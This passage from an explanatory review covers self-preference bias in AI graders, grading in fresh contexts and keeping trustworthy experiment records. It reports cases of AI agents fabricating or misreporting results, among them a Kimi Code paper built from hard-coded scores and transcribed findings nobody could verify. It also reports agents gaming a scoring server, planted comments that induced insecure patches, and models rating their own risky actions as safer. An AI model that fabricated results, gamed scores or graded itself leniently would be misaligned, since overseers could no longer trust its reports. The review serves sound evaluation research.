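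The harmful rate looks like proof of bias, but a grader that can't solve a question may prefer a wrong answer whoever wrote it. Roytburg and colleagues correct for this with their substitute answers from other models:

remaining bias = probability of choosing its own losing answer − probability of choosing another model's losing answer

The method compares both answers with the same better answer from a third model. If several other models also lost on that question, it averages the results for their answers.

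| Grader and task | Chose own losing answer | Chose substitute | Remaining bias (points) | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics | 54.1% | 34.1% | +20.0 | 20 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, general knowledge | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 | 58 |
| Gemma 2 9B, truthfulness | 28.9% | 16.6% | +12.3 | 283 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, mathematics | 30.6% | 35.7% | −5.1 | 144 |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 | 59 |

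All five graders seem to favour their own work to some degree in the uncorrected results, but the corrected results show that Llama 3.2 3B and GPT-4 prefer the substitutes.

Roytburg and colleagues describe the effect of their correction with the figure 89.6%, but they define it in three different ways. In the body of the latest version of the paper, they attribute an average of 89.6% of measured self-preference to uncertainty on hard questions, and in the conclusion they give the remainder as 10.4%. In the abstract on the conference page, they write that 51% of earlier findings remain statistically significant, "covering 89.6% of total self-preference probability mass", which could mean that most of the bias survived the correction. In the lay summary on the same page, they report that true self-preference was absent in 89.6% of instances, which is hard to reconcile with half of the findings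 remaining significant.

The results support the version in the body. Its figure matches the average percentage reduction across 50 combinations of grader and dataset, excluding the four results on news summaries. Including those four would make the average 93.5%.

Even so, the 89.6% reduction does not mean that 89.6% of self-preference is spurious. In some combinations the reduction exceeded 100% because the grader preferred the substitutes, and these offset cases in which much of the bias remained. The reduction is also measured from the rate at which graders chose their own losing answers, which reflects more than bias. A grader that tossed a coin would choose them half the time, and the correction would reduce that rate by 100% even though the grader had no bias. The percentage points that remain after the correction are more informative than the percentage reduction.

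After the correction, seven of the eleven graders still had a statistically significant preference for their own answers on general knowledge. So did all three graders tested on truthfulness, by 9 to 12 points, but only the two largest Qwen models did on mathematics. The correction also changed which graders looked most biased. On code, Qwen2.5-72B had one of the lowest rates of choosing its own losing answers before the correction, but the most remaining bias of any grader after it.

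The correction has two weaknesses. Stronger models make fewer mistakes, which leaves fewer questions to test them on, and the 20-point result for Qwen2.5-72B comes from 20 questions. Two losing answers can also be wrong in different ways, and one can be more plausible than the other. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis on questions where the substitute gave the same wrong answer as the grader, and the results were similar but less precise.

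### Why the correction doesn't make a grader safe

The correction shows whether a grader treats work differently because it produced that work. A researcher comparing models needs to know whether the scores are fair, and they can be unfair even without favouritism.

Suppose a grader treats every author alike, but wrongly passes half of the failures on questions it can't solve and a tenth of the failures on questions it can. Its own 100 failures are all on questions it can't solve, so it passes 50 of them. Another model's 100 failures are split evenly between the two kinds of question, so the grader passes 30 of those. The grader's overestimation ratio is 50/30, or about 1.67. Roytburg and colleagues' method would correctly find no self-preference here, but the grader's scores for its own work would still be too high relative to the other model's.

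This may explain part of GPT-5's ratio of 20 on LiveCodeBench. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* tested a related explanation, that strong models' mistakes are harder for any grader to detect. It grouped the programs by how accurately all twelve graders had judged them and recalculated the ratios within each group. GPT-5's ratio fell to about 14 among the hardest programs and 7 among easier ones. Difficulty therefore explains some of the effect, but far from all of it. The ratio for another OpenAI model, GPT-oss-120B, fell from 6.0 to 1.1 in the hardest group, where it no longer differed reliably from 1, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratio hardly changed.

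These groups reflect how hard a program is to grade on average, not whether the particular grader could have solved the problem. The study therefore does not fully answer Roytburg and colleagues' objection. A full answer would require comparing GPT-5's verdicts on its own failures with its verdicts on other models' failures on the same problems.

The two groups also disagree about whether reasoning helps. Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues found that graders chose their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned at length before giving a verdict. After Roytburg and colleagues' correction, the effect was inconsistent. When the graders reasoned first, Llama 3.3 70B's remaining bias on general knowledge fell from 23 points to 10, but Qwen2.5-14B's remaining bias on mathematics rose from −3 to 18. A test of a grader should therefore use the same reasoning settings as the study in which the grader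 will be used.

### Choosing a measure

The right measure depends on the form of the verdicts and on which reference ratings the researcher can get.

| Study | Suitable measure | What can still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Three or more models grade all authors, with no outside standard | Residuals | Honest differences in taste, and errors that graders share |
| Numerical scores, with human scores for a sample | Regression | Random error in the human scores |
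| Pass-or-fail items, with tests or human verdicts | Overestimation rates for own and other work | A grader's own failures may be harder for it to detect |
| Choices between two answers, with an answer key | Substitution of another model's losing answer | Small samples, and no warning of errors that affect everyone's work |
| Choices between open-ended answers, with no answer key | Pairs of equal quality, after a competence test | Quality differences within pairs, and a general taste for the grader's style |

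A test for self-preference should use the same grading format as the study. On IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, self-preference was much stronger when graders chose between two answers than when they scored each answer separately. A researcher who tests a grader on pairs and then uses it to fill in a rubric will probably overestimate its self-preference.

For pass-or-fail items, the precision of the test depends on the number of failures rather than the number of items. If a grader marks 100 failures by its own model and 100 by other models, and wrongly passes about 30% of each, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two rates extends about 13 percentage points either way. This test would detect a large bias but could easily miss one of five or ten points.

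The misbehaviour verdicts in the Claude Code experiment are of this kind. The graders found no misbehaviour in Claude's 100 replies to the planted note, so a person could check those for missed cases, and GPT-4o's 100 replies for both missed cases and false accusations. At six minutes a reply, checking all 200 would take about 20 hours. If the person also found no misbehaviour by Claude, the graders' verdicts on Claude would be correct for this item, but there would be no failures from which to calculate an overestimation rate.

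## Keeping a trustworthy record when a model runs the experiment

When a model runs an experiment and keeps its own records, a reader can't assume that the graded replies are the ones the author model produced. One study of self-review shows how a weak record can undermine a result, and how much of that result held up in an audit.

### The Cross-Context Review study

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested whether a model finds more errors in its own work when it reviews the work in a new session. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 artefacts in Korean: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. It then planted five errors in each, 150 in total. One planted error, for example, made a function that counts business days include Saturdays. Opus 4.6 reviewed every artefact three times under each of four conditions, for a total of 360 reviews.

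| Condition | Session | What the reviewer could see |
|---|---|---|
| Self-review | The one that wrote the artefact | The whole conversation |
| Repeated self-review | The one that wrote the artefact | The whole conversation, including a first review |
| Sub-agent review | New | The original request and the artefact |
| Cross-context review | New | The artefact only |

Repeated self-review was meant to separate the benefit of a new session from the benefit of reviewing twice. Sub-agent review tested whether knowing the user's request helps.

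A program compared the problems in each review with the planted errors. Song summarised the result as an F1 score, which combines the share of reported problems that match a planted error with the share of planted errors found. A review that reports five problems, two of which match planted errors, has an F1 of 40%. In the first version of the paper, from March 2026, cross-context review beat all three alternatives, with p-values of 0.008 or lower.

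Song later reused the records for another paper, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), and found problems with them. Song originally planned for a program to call a Claude model directly through Anthropic's API, but lacked the credits and used Claude Code instead. The main Claude Code session started each review as a sub-agent, then transcribed the findings into result files. Nobody kept the reviewers' original replies or recorded the prompts they actually received. In several runs, all 30 files have the same timestamp.

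For the third run of self-review, 92% of the descriptions of findings appear word for word in the script that wrote the result files. A script that only saves replies would not need to contain their text, so the main session had apparently typed the findings into it. The session may have copied real reviews faithfully, edited them or made them up, and the files would look the same in each case. Song excluded this run and describes the others as "unverified rather than known to be clean".

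| Condition | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average F1 | p-value against cross-context review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-context review | 37.2% | 25.0% | 23.7% | 28.6% | – |
| Self-review | 25.7% | 28.6% | 19.4% (excluded) | 27.1% | 0.26 |
| Sub-agent review | 23.8% | 20.8% | 26.9% | 23.8% | 0.057 |
| Repeated self-review | 18.7% | 22.5% | 23.9% | 21.7% | 0.004 |

After Song adjusted the p-values for three comparisons, cross-context review was still significantly better than a second review in the same session, but no longer significantly better than a single self-review. With the excluded run put back, all three differences would be significant, so the study's broadest claim had depended on 30 records that nobody could verify.

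The first version had also tested only run 1 and wrongly stated that the ranking held in all three runs. Even in the result that survived, run 1 accounts for nearly nine tenths of the gap between 28.6% and 21.7%, and run 3 shows no gap. The test that gave p = 0.004 averages the runs before comparing the 30 artefacts, so it could not detect a fault that affected a whole run, such as a change in how the main session transcribed the findings.

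Language is another possible explanation. Reviews in the original session were in Korean, like the artefacts, while many cross-context reviews were in English, including 20 of the 30 in run 1. English may have helped the model reason, but it may also have lowered its scores, because the scoring program compared keywords in each finding with a Korean description of the error.

The scoring program gives a finding three points for naming the exact line of a planted error or one point for a line within five of it, up to four points for shared keywords, and one point for the right type of error. Two points are enough for a match. A reviewer that reports a missing comment on the right line therefore gets credit for an error it didn't identify. A finding that describes the error correctly in English, but gives a line number ten lines away, could score only one point and be counted as a false alarm.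 Reports of genuine errors that nobody planted also count as false alarms. Song did not check the matches by hand.

The choice of program strongly affects the scores. *More Rounds, More Noise* (Song, 2026), a follow-up study, used a program that handled Korean word endings better and allowed looser text matches. The F1 for a single fresh-session review rose from 28.6% to 37.6%, which Song attributes to the new program and not to better reviews. That increase is larger than any difference between the average scores in the original study. The follow-up also repeats the original claim that a fresh session beats self-review, so a result based partly on the doubtful run had already spread to a second paper.

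### What to fix before grading

Researchers should write down the rubric, the thresholds and the rules for excluding data before they see any scores. *Deliberate Epistemic Uncertainty* describes an experiment in which Claude Code tested a warning about planted instructions. The experiment shows how much the threshold on a 0-to-3 score can matter.

| Score that counts as identifying the note | Effect of the warning on Claude | Effect of the warning on GPT-4o |
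|---|---|---|
| 2 or higher | 90% to 100% (+10 points) | 52% to 82% (+30 points) |
| 3 only | 54% to 82% (+28 points) | 4% to 14% (+10 points) |

The post reports both thresholds. GPT-4o appears to benefit more from the warning under the lower threshold, while Claude appears to benefit more under the stricter one. A researcher who picked a threshold after seeing the scores could have reported either conclusion.

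*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) set its standards in advance for a benchmark in which AI agents write follow-ups to scientific papers. Scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, stated what a successful paper would have to contain. Claude Opus 5 drafted the rubrics from their answers, and the scientists made 112 edits. The agents received all the conditions before they started, including a rule that every number in the paper must trace to a log entry.

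People sometimes have to correct a rule or a label after grading has begun, and they should then report the results from before and after the change. For *Beyond fabrication*, an audit of papers from the same benchmark, two annotators independently labelled 48 numbers. Four of the first annotator's labels broke the written rules, and the annotator revised them after a consistency review. Agreement between the annotators (kappa) rose from 0.75 to 0.89. The paper reports both figures, so readers can see how much the revisions raised agreement.

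Exclusion rules should cover timeouts, refusals and replies that a program cannot read. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, 14 reviews by models from other companies had failed, and the original scoring treated them as reviews that found nothing. Eight of the 14 were in one condition, where excluding the failures raised F1 from 24.6% to 27.0%. The choice also moved the p-value for one comparison between reviewers from 0.071 to 0.020, across the usual threshold of 0.05. Song set the exclusion rules only after the audit, having already checked part of their effect. The main results are reported with and without the exclusions.

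A program should save each reply as soon as it arrives, before any model reads or summarises it. The record should include the exact prompt, the full reply, the model version, the settings, the time and any error message. If a study uses sub-agents, the researcher should keep their original session transcripts as well as the main session's account of them. In the Claude Code experiment, the supervisor had the agent keep detailed logs and summaries of their discussions, because Claude Code loses detail when it compresses long sessions. Such notes help an agent continue its work, but they can't replace the original replies.

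Researchers should number the planned runs in advance and keep all of them, including pilots and failures, so that a missing run leaves a gap in the numbering. The Claude Code experiment, for example, should have 400 reply files.

Each reply also needs a random identifier, and the key that links identifiers to models and conditions should be stored where the grader can't open it. Denying an agent access is a stronger safeguard than telling it not to look. Song ran GPT-5.4 through a coding agent that could read files in its working directory, and has no record of which directory that was. GPT-5.4 didn't mention an answer file in any of its findings, but it could still have opened one.

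Researchers should shuffle the replies before dividing them among graders. In the Claude Code experiment, eight sub-agents graded 50 replies each, and each of the eight combinations of model and condition also had 50 replies. If each sub-agent had graded one combination, researchers could not have distinguished a grader's strictness from a real effect.

Code should check whatever it can, starting with whether the data are intact. Only one of those eight sub-agents flagged a fault in the data that affected 68% of runs, or about 272 replies. Each sub-agent graded 50 replies, so at least six received faulty data and at least five of them did not flag it. A short program can check all 400 files for empty replies, missing sections or a missing planted note. The supervisor still preferred sub-agents to short grading requests, because the sub-agents applied more judgment and one caught a bug in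 how the code read the data. Researchers can use sub-agents for grading and a program for the checks that need no judgment.

### Comparing agent-written papers with their files

It is hard to tell from a finished paper whether the record behind it is sound. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), three coding agents produced 117 computer science papers. An automated reviewer that saw only the text gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10, about the same as human submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference.

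The researchers then inspected each paper's code, logs and results. The paper did not match the files in 5% of papers by OpenAI's coding agent Codex, 31% of those by Claude Code and 77% of those by Moonshot AI's Kimi Code. One Claude Code paper reported using 87 benchmark programs, but the files supported only 20. For one Kimi Code paper, the agent had written the desired scores into the code and generated "results" by varying them randomly. Comparing that paper with its results file might not have exposed the fabrication, because the numbers in both came from the same invented scores. The evidence was in the script that produced the file, as in Song's audit.

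Lee and colleagues found that 114 of 135 papers by nine agents failed an integrity check, often because they described work the agents had not done or gave numbers that contradicted the logs. GPT-6-Astra graded the papers and also wrote the most that passed, 11 of its 15. Favouritism is unlikely to fully explain this, since Claude Opus 5.5 also put OpenAI's agents first when it graded 30 of the papers for *Beyond fabrication*.

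*Beyond fabrication* traced 256 numbers from 18 of the submissions and found 53 results that the files did not support. Of these, 47 were in the files, but the papers misdescribed them. Some papers reported a standard deviation as an average, or a single run as the average of several. The other six numbers were not in the files.

A program that only searches the files for a number will therefore miss most errors. In the audit, this test accepted between 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers. A better program compared the words around each number with the labels in the result files, and required the reported value to match better than nearby false values. It accepted 85 numbers, and the annotators had found the right source for 78 of them. Given the same evidence as the annotators, Claude Opus 5.5 recognised many more of the correct numbers than the program did, but it also accepted 19 of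 the 53 unsupported ones, while the program accepted seven.

The program certified only about a quarter of the results, but most of the rest were also traceable. A person needs to look at any number that fails this kind of check, but the failure is not evidence of misconduct.

Rerunning the code is a useful test, but it can miss problems. *Beyond the Text* (2026) audited 96 sets of files produced by research agents and found that 33 reproduced the results in their papers. In eight of those 33, the code did not do what the paper claimed. The most common problems across all 96 were undisclosed changes to the method and leaks of test answers into the training data. Code with such a leak can give the same inflated score every time it runs.

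### Keeping the score away from the agents

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes how Anthropic separated its automated alignment researchers from their scores. The researchers were nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents, which looked for better ways to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. A method scored 0 if the strong model did no better than the weaker one, and 1 if it did as well as a strong model trained on correct labels.

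The researchers removed the correct labels for the training and test data from the sandboxes (isolated computing environments) where the agents worked. The agents sent their predictions to a remote server, which returned only a score. The researchers also kept important logs outside the sandboxes so an agent could not delete them by accident.

This prevented the agents from editing their scores or reading the answers from a file. They could still learn about the answers from the scores, because they could submit as many predictions as they liked. Some trained a method with many random seeds, kept the luckiest result and built on it. Agents also resubmitted the same predictions with one answer changed, and used the higher score to tell which answer was right. On programming problems, they bypassed the weak teacher by running the code to see which solutions worked.

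None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Limiting submissions suppressed them only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours of work. At more practical limits, the agents rationed their submissions and kept using the tricks.

The agents scored 0.97, compared with 0.23 for two researchers who had spent seven days tuning earlier methods. Since the agents could tune their methods against the test set, the 0.97 probably overstates how well the methods would work elsewhere. Wen and colleagues therefore tried two of the methods on mathematics and programming data that the agents had not used to develop them. The best method worked on both, while the other failed on programming. Wen and colleagues also tried one of the top methods on Anthropic's production training system, where the gain was too small to distinguish from noise. A separate scoring server protects the score, but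 checking whether the methods work elsewhere requires data that the agents have never submitted answers for.

### What to ask for before believing a study

A reader can check most of a study's record without repeating the experiment.

| Ask to see | What to check |
|---|---|
| The dated rubric, thresholds and exclusion rules | They were in place before the first grade, and the paper lists any later changes |
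| The complete prompts and replies | A program saved them, and a random sample matches what the grader received |
| A list of every run, including failures | The number of files is right, and the timestamps are plausible for separate requests |
| The scripts that wrote the result files | They do not contain the results |
| The storage location of the key and the answers | Neither the graders nor the agents under test could open them |
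| The source of each main number | It belongs to the model, condition and statistic named in the paper |
| Results for each run, with and without exclusions | The conclusion does not depend on one run or one exclusion |

The original replies matter most. With them, another researcher can correct a poor rubric or replace a biased grader and score everything again.

The post on the Claude Code experiment also leaves unclear what happened to the runs affected by the data fault. It doesn't include the fault among its six listed limitations, and the line that should link to the code and data appears to contain an unfilled placeholder. The researcher may have repaired the data before the final analysis, but readers can't confirm this from the post.

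## Grading in a fresh context

Once the author model's output has been reliably recorded, the researcher must decide how much of the record the grader sees. Isolation keeps the original conversation hidden from the grader. In an engineering post about long-running agents, Anthropic explains that this is needed because agents tend to praise their own work confidently when they evaluate it, even when a person can see that it is mediocre. The problem is worst on subjective tasks such as design.

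### How to isolate a grader

If a study has saved its replies, a short program can do the work:

1. Copy one reply from the raw log. Asking the author's session to paste or summarise its own work would give that session control over what the grader sees.
2. Add the rubric and whatever the rubric refers to, such as the task or a reference answer. Leave out the author's reasoning, its comments on its own work and any earlier verdict.
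3. Open a new context with a separate request or session. If the grader is a coding agent, switch off its memory and start it in an empty folder, so that it can't read project notes or old results.
4. Put the material in the user's turn, as something to assess.
5. Save the verdict, close the session and start the next item from the same empty state.

In *More Rounds, More Noise*, Song isolated each review by starting it with a separate command, so nothing carried over from earlier sessions. The Claude Code experiment only partly isolated its grading. Its sub-agents started in new contexts, but they were not blinded to the hypothesis, and each graded 50 replies.

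Some rubrics apply to a whole conversation, for example whether an agent hid a mistake from the user. The grader then needs the transcript, which should appear as labelled text inside a user message to the grader. If the program instead loads the transcript as a conversation to continue, the agent's turns become the grader's own.

Grading in a fresh context is usually cheap. Song estimates that a fresh review takes about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), while the session that produced the work often exceeds 50,000. Asking for the grade in the original session can save money, because the provider can reuse its stored processing of the conversation, but Khullar and colleagues warn that doing so probably makes the verdicts worse.

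### What the grader still needs to know

Removing too much context also causes errors. In the Claude Code experiment, a reply that recommends the company's own fund would look like ordinary advice to a grader that hadn't seen the planted note. The grader therefore needs the user's question, the note and the reply, but not the hypothesis or the warning whose effect the experiment measured.

It is less clear whether extra background helps. In Song's Cross-Context Review study, giving a fresh reviewer the original request did not improve its reviews. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, varied the background in more detail. When a coding agent finished a task, a critic started in a new context with the task description and access to the agent's workspace. The critic ran its own checks and reported problems for the agent to fix, and automatic tests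 then scored the repaired work.

Every critic worked from the task and the agent's changes. Some also saw a log of the steps the agent had taken, and some also used the agent's claims about its work. The table shows the average gain across seven coding models, in percentage points of tasks solved. Terminal-Bench consists of command-line tasks, and SWE-bench Verified of bugs from real software projects.

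| What guided the critic | What it saw of the work | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task alone | Changes | +6.9 | +6.6 |
| Task alone | Changes and log | +9.5 | +3.9 |
| Task and agent's claims | Changes | +5.9 | +5.1 |
| Task and agent's claims | Changes and log | +8.4 | +6.1 |

The log helped on Terminal-Bench but did not consistently help on SWE-bench Verified. On a third set of tasks, which included games and interactive charts, critics that saw only the changes did better. The agent's claims also made no consistent difference.

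The new context may not be the only cause of these gains, because the critic was also a different model from the seven agents. The gains also measure the repaired work, not the critic's verdicts, so a critic could find enough faults to improve the code and still grade too generously.

A researcher can reasonably start by giving the grader the task and the output, then add material only when a rubric item depends on it. The researcher can test an addition by grading a small sample with and without it. The grader should then get the same kinds of material for every output being compared.

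### Why each item needs its own context

Earlier verdicts can influence later ones, even in a session that contains nothing from the author. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, gave models the same yes-or-no questions about code review, content moderation and nutrition, either in a clean conversation or after a series of mostly "yes" or mostly "no" answers. On average, the history changed the probability of a "no" by about five percentage points, and the effect was roughly twice as large on items where the model was initially uncertain.

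A five-point shift would change two or three verdicts in a batch of 50. Smaller batches may not help, since the shift was the same after five turns as after 50.

Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, tested the effect of a different kind of conversation history. Three models checked mathematics solutions that human annotators had marked correct throughout, so any error a model reported was a false alarm. The context already contained either an exchange in which the model had checked and repaired another solution or an unrelated exchange of similar length.

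The earlier check and repair lowered the false-alarm rate by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points in all 15 combinations of model and wording. The models became more reluctant to report an error, but not detectably better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. This reluctance was not necessarily harmful, since a manual check of 50 false alarms found that 82% were simply wrong. It is still a problem for an experiment, because models grade the first item in a session more strictly than later ones.

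The direction of the shift is hard to predict. Temkit found that verdicts drifted towards the answers already in the conversation, which suggests that finding one error should lead a grader to find more. But in Mazaheri and Mazaheri's clearest test, on Ministral-3-14B, a history that contained a real error lowered false alarms even further. Since researchers can't rely on a standard correction, they should avoid the shared history.

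When items must be graded in batches, Temkit recommends mixing those likely to get a "yes" with those likely to get a "no", but says some drift towards "no" will probably remain. Grading one item at a time also has a disadvantage, because the grader can't notice a fault that runs through the whole dataset. A program has to look for those faults.

### The same work in three positions

The main evidence for isolation comes from Khullar and colleagues, who kept the graded work the same and changed where it appeared. They report results for ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, although their list names eleven. In the code correctness test, a model received a bug report with the relevant files and wrote a patch. It rated the patch's correctness from 1 to 10, and the project's own tests showed whether the patch worked. The researchers used bugs that a weaker model had failed to fix, which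 made plausible but wrong patches more likely.

| Format | Where the patch appeared | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| New context | In the user's message | 0.99 |
| Previous turn | In the model's last reply, before a request to rate it | 0.92 |
| Same turn | In the same reply as the rating | 0.89 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the ratings separate passing patches from failing ones. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen passing patch has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as half. Suppose two passing patches get 9 and 7, and two failing ones get 8 and 3. The passing patch has the higher rating in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Perfect separation gives 1, and random ratings give 0.5.

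In a new context, the model put about one pair of patches in 100 in the wrong order. The error rate rose to 8 in 100 when the patch was in the model's previous turn and 11 in 100 when it was in the same turn. The ratings of failing patches rose more than those of passing ones. General leniency cannot explain the extra errors, because adding a point to every rating would leave the order the same. Passing patches may have had less room to rise on a scale that ends at 10, but the ratings still became less useful for catching bad code.

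The paper is inconsistent about which model produced these figures. The text names Claude Sonnet 4 as the grader, but according to the caption of the matching chart, GPT-5 rated its own code and Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's code for comparison. The caption is more plausible for the figures in the table, since GPT-5 wrote all the code in the chart and only GPT-5 could have been grading its own work. The drop from 0.99 to 0.89 therefore probably describes one model on one task, not an average of ten.

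A second experiment tested how often the model approved unsafe code. The researchers planted comments in the files that seemed to come from a maintainer and encouraged security flaws such as unsafe database queries. They kept only the patches in which the model had followed the comment, so every approval was a mistake. In one setting, the model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when it appeared as the model's own work.

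In a simulation with confidential emails, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a document 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new context, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Reversals in this direction were five to ten times as common as the opposite. *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, an earlier version of the research, reports a smaller average effect. After being made to click a phishing link, models rated the click 20% less risky than when they judged it in isolation.

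Khullar and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 different budgets for hidden reasoning when it rated the security of code, and found that longer reasoning did not consistently reduce bias. In some cases the bias did weaken as the reasoning grew longer. They suggest this is because long reasoning makes the code look less like something the model has just written.

In the previous-turn format, the program inserted the saved patch as the model's last reply and asked for a rating, without a long working session before it, so the bias can appear without one. The study did not test whether the bias grows or shrinks in real sessions with many turns.

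A new context removed most of the bias in the code-correctness test. Models then rated their own patches about the same as other models' patches, and the paper attributes the bias to where the work appears. However, comparing average ratings doesn't correct for differences in the quality of each model's patches. A model that wrote worse code than other models but rated it equally highly would be favouring itself. Residuals from the full table of graders and authors would be a better test.

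### Why tests on other models' work miss the bias

Developers often test a grader on a fixed set of examples that other models or people wrote. This is convenient because the examples can have reliable labels and every grader can receive the same ones. But it can also make asking for a grade in a follow-up question look as good as asking in a new context.

Khullar and colleagues tested this by inserting one model's patch into another model's previous turn, so that the patch appeared to be the second model's own reply. The inflation occurred mainly when the grader had written the patch itself, and often disappeared otherwise. Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's code with an AUROC of 0.99 even when the code appeared in Claude's own turn.

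Self-grading bias therefore depends both on whether the grader wrote the work and on whether the conversation presents it as the grader's own. A grader may respond to something recognisable in its own work, but only when the work is also presented that way. A test that presents work from another source as the grader's own reproduces only the second condition.

Suppose a developer tests a coding agent on other models' patches, finds that failing patches usually get a 5, and sets the approval threshold at 7. If the agent then gives its own failing patches a 7 in follow-up turns, it will approve them, and the original test will not have revealed this. A valid test has to use the agent's own work, presented in the same format as in the real system.

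The pattern has exceptions. In 200 computer-use scenarios, about half of them involving phishing or scams, ratings shifted even though the graders had not generated the actions. The shifts varied in direction on essays that the models had not written. Leniency was more common according to the paper's text, but in its table of average shifts, seven of ten models are marked as harsher when the essay appeared as their own. Tests on work that the grader didn't produce can therefore detect some effects of position, but finding no shift in them doesn't show that the grader will judge its own work without bias.

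### Does a new context help a model find errors?

A new context could make ratings less generous without helping the model find more mistakes. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, studied the second question by placing the same error either in the model's own turn or in the user's message. If the model's turn said that 1 + 1 is 3, for example, it might simply stop there. If the user's message contained the same answer, the model might correct it. Tsui calls the difference the *self-correction blind spot*:

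blind spot = 1 − (share corrected in the model's turn ÷ share corrected in the user's message)

Llama 3.1 8B reached the right answer on 65.2% of the altered school mathematics problems when the error was in the user's message, but on only 1.9% when it was in the model's own turn. Its blind spot, the relative drop between those two rates, was therefore 97% (1 − 1.9/65.2). The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training, so these models corrected errors in their own turn only about a third as often as errors in the user's message.

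The models could correct many of these errors when they appeared in the user's message, so lack of knowledge does not explain the gap. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. Tsui also measured how the internal activity of two small models differed between the two positions. Subtracting the average difference while the model processed an error in its own turn raised Llama 3.1 8B's success on the mathematics problems from 1.9% to as much as 31.4%. An equally large change in a random direction had almost no effect.

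Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data that contain few examples of a model correcting itself. Reasoning training includes many such examples, and models trained this way had small or even negative blind spots. The 64.5% figure is therefore a poor guide to current reasoning models. It also doesn't measure grading, because when the error was in the model's own turn, the model was free to continue but nobody asked it to check the answer. Khullar and colleagues asked for a verdict and found a bias in reasoning models too.

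The benefit looks much smaller on natural mistakes. Tsui took errors that three small models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them in the user's message. The models reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases. They had the knowledge to catch at least that share of the errors, and possibly more, but the result suggests that a model will still miss many of its own mistakes in a new context.

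Song's test with planted errors is also less encouraging than the rating experiments. After the correction to the data, a fresh session was not significantly better than a single self-review. Song notes that the comparison changed two things at once, because the reviewer in the fresh session also could not see the original request.

The results are compatible. Khullar and colleagues asked for a rating of work the model had just produced, including its natural mistakes. Song asked for a list of faults and counted those that matched errors planted after the writing was finished. Self-attribution bias was strongest on a model's own work, which planted errors resemble less, and Song's scoring program was too crude to detect a small improvement. The evidence for isolation is therefore stronger for ratings and approvals than for finding faults. Since a new context is easy to start, it is a sensible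 default for both.

### Asking the author and reviewing again

Reviewers of human work often ask the author to explain unclear points. In *More Rounds, More Noise*, Song tested whether this helps Claude Opus 4.6 review the 30 artefacts from the original study, each with five planted errors. After a first review, the model wrote questions about the artefact. A second session answered them in the role of author, and a third, given the questions and answers, reviewed the artefact again. The second session had seen only the artefact and the questions, so it couldn't explain what the original author had intended.

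The table gives averages per artefact, with F1 again as the overall score.

| Review | Planted errors found | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One review | 2.64 | 5.23 | 37.6% |
| Second review with questions and answers | 3.03 | 8.47 | 30.3% |
| Second review with questions only | 2.96 | 9.17 | 29.3% |
| Second review with no added information | 3.10 | 9.70 | 26.3% |

The discussion helped the reviewer find about 15% more of the planted errors but produced 62% more false alarms. Song suggests that a reviewer under pressure to find something new starts to invent problems. Some reviewers also criticised the discussion. In one pilot review, three of the four new findings were about the author's answers. Telling reviewers to ignore mistakes in the answers reduced false alarms only from 11.4 to 10.5 per artefact.

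The scoring method makes a second round look worse than it might be in practice, because it adds the new findings to the old ones and the second reviewer can't withdraw a false alarm from the first. A grader that gives each reply one score doesn't accumulate findings, so the result is better evidence against repeated searches for faults than against reconsidering a verdict.

Parallel reviews avoided the problem. When Song kept only the findings that at least two of three independent reviews had reported, F1 was 39.3%. This was significantly better than the review with questions and answers, but only slightly above the 37.6% for a single review.

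Zhang and colleagues found that more checking can help in a different setting, where extra rounds or critics raised the Terminal-Bench solve rate by up to 3.5 percentage points. Their critics could run the code, and an agent could examine a finding before changing anything. A false alarm therefore lowered the final score only if it led to a bad change, whereas Song counted every false alarm as an error.

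If a grader lacks information it needs, the researcher should correct the rubric or add the missing material for every item, then grade them all again. Letting the grader talk to the author instead would give each item a different history and bring back some of the influence that isolation removed.

### What stays the same in a new context

A new session uses the same model weights, the numbers set in training, so the grader has the same preferences as the author. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, links self-preference to *perplexity*, a measure of how unlikely a text is according to a model. Training teaches a model to produce text that has low perplexity for that model, and model graders tend to give such text higher scores. The grader can therefore favour its own writing even when it can't see the original conversation.

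A grader can favour its own work mainly through rare mistakes, as GPT-5's verdicts on LiveCodeBench showed. Such mistakes may barely change an average rating, so this bias is consistent with the finding that models rated their own and others' patches about equally in a new context.

Grading in a new context also does not remove errors that the author and grader share. If a model is wrong about what a programming function does when it writes code, it will probably make the same mistake when it reviews that code, and three copies in separate contexts may all grade the code as correct.

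A fresh review can still miss errors, as happened with Song's own paper, *Cross-Context Review*. A new session reviewed the draft and found 15 errors, including two contradictions between the abstract and the tables, but it missed incorrect or invented author names in seven of the 15 references. Another new session found those when it focused on the references. The first published version still credited Tsui with figures that, according to Song, do not appear in Tsui's paper. Song found that mistake later by comparing every citation with its source.

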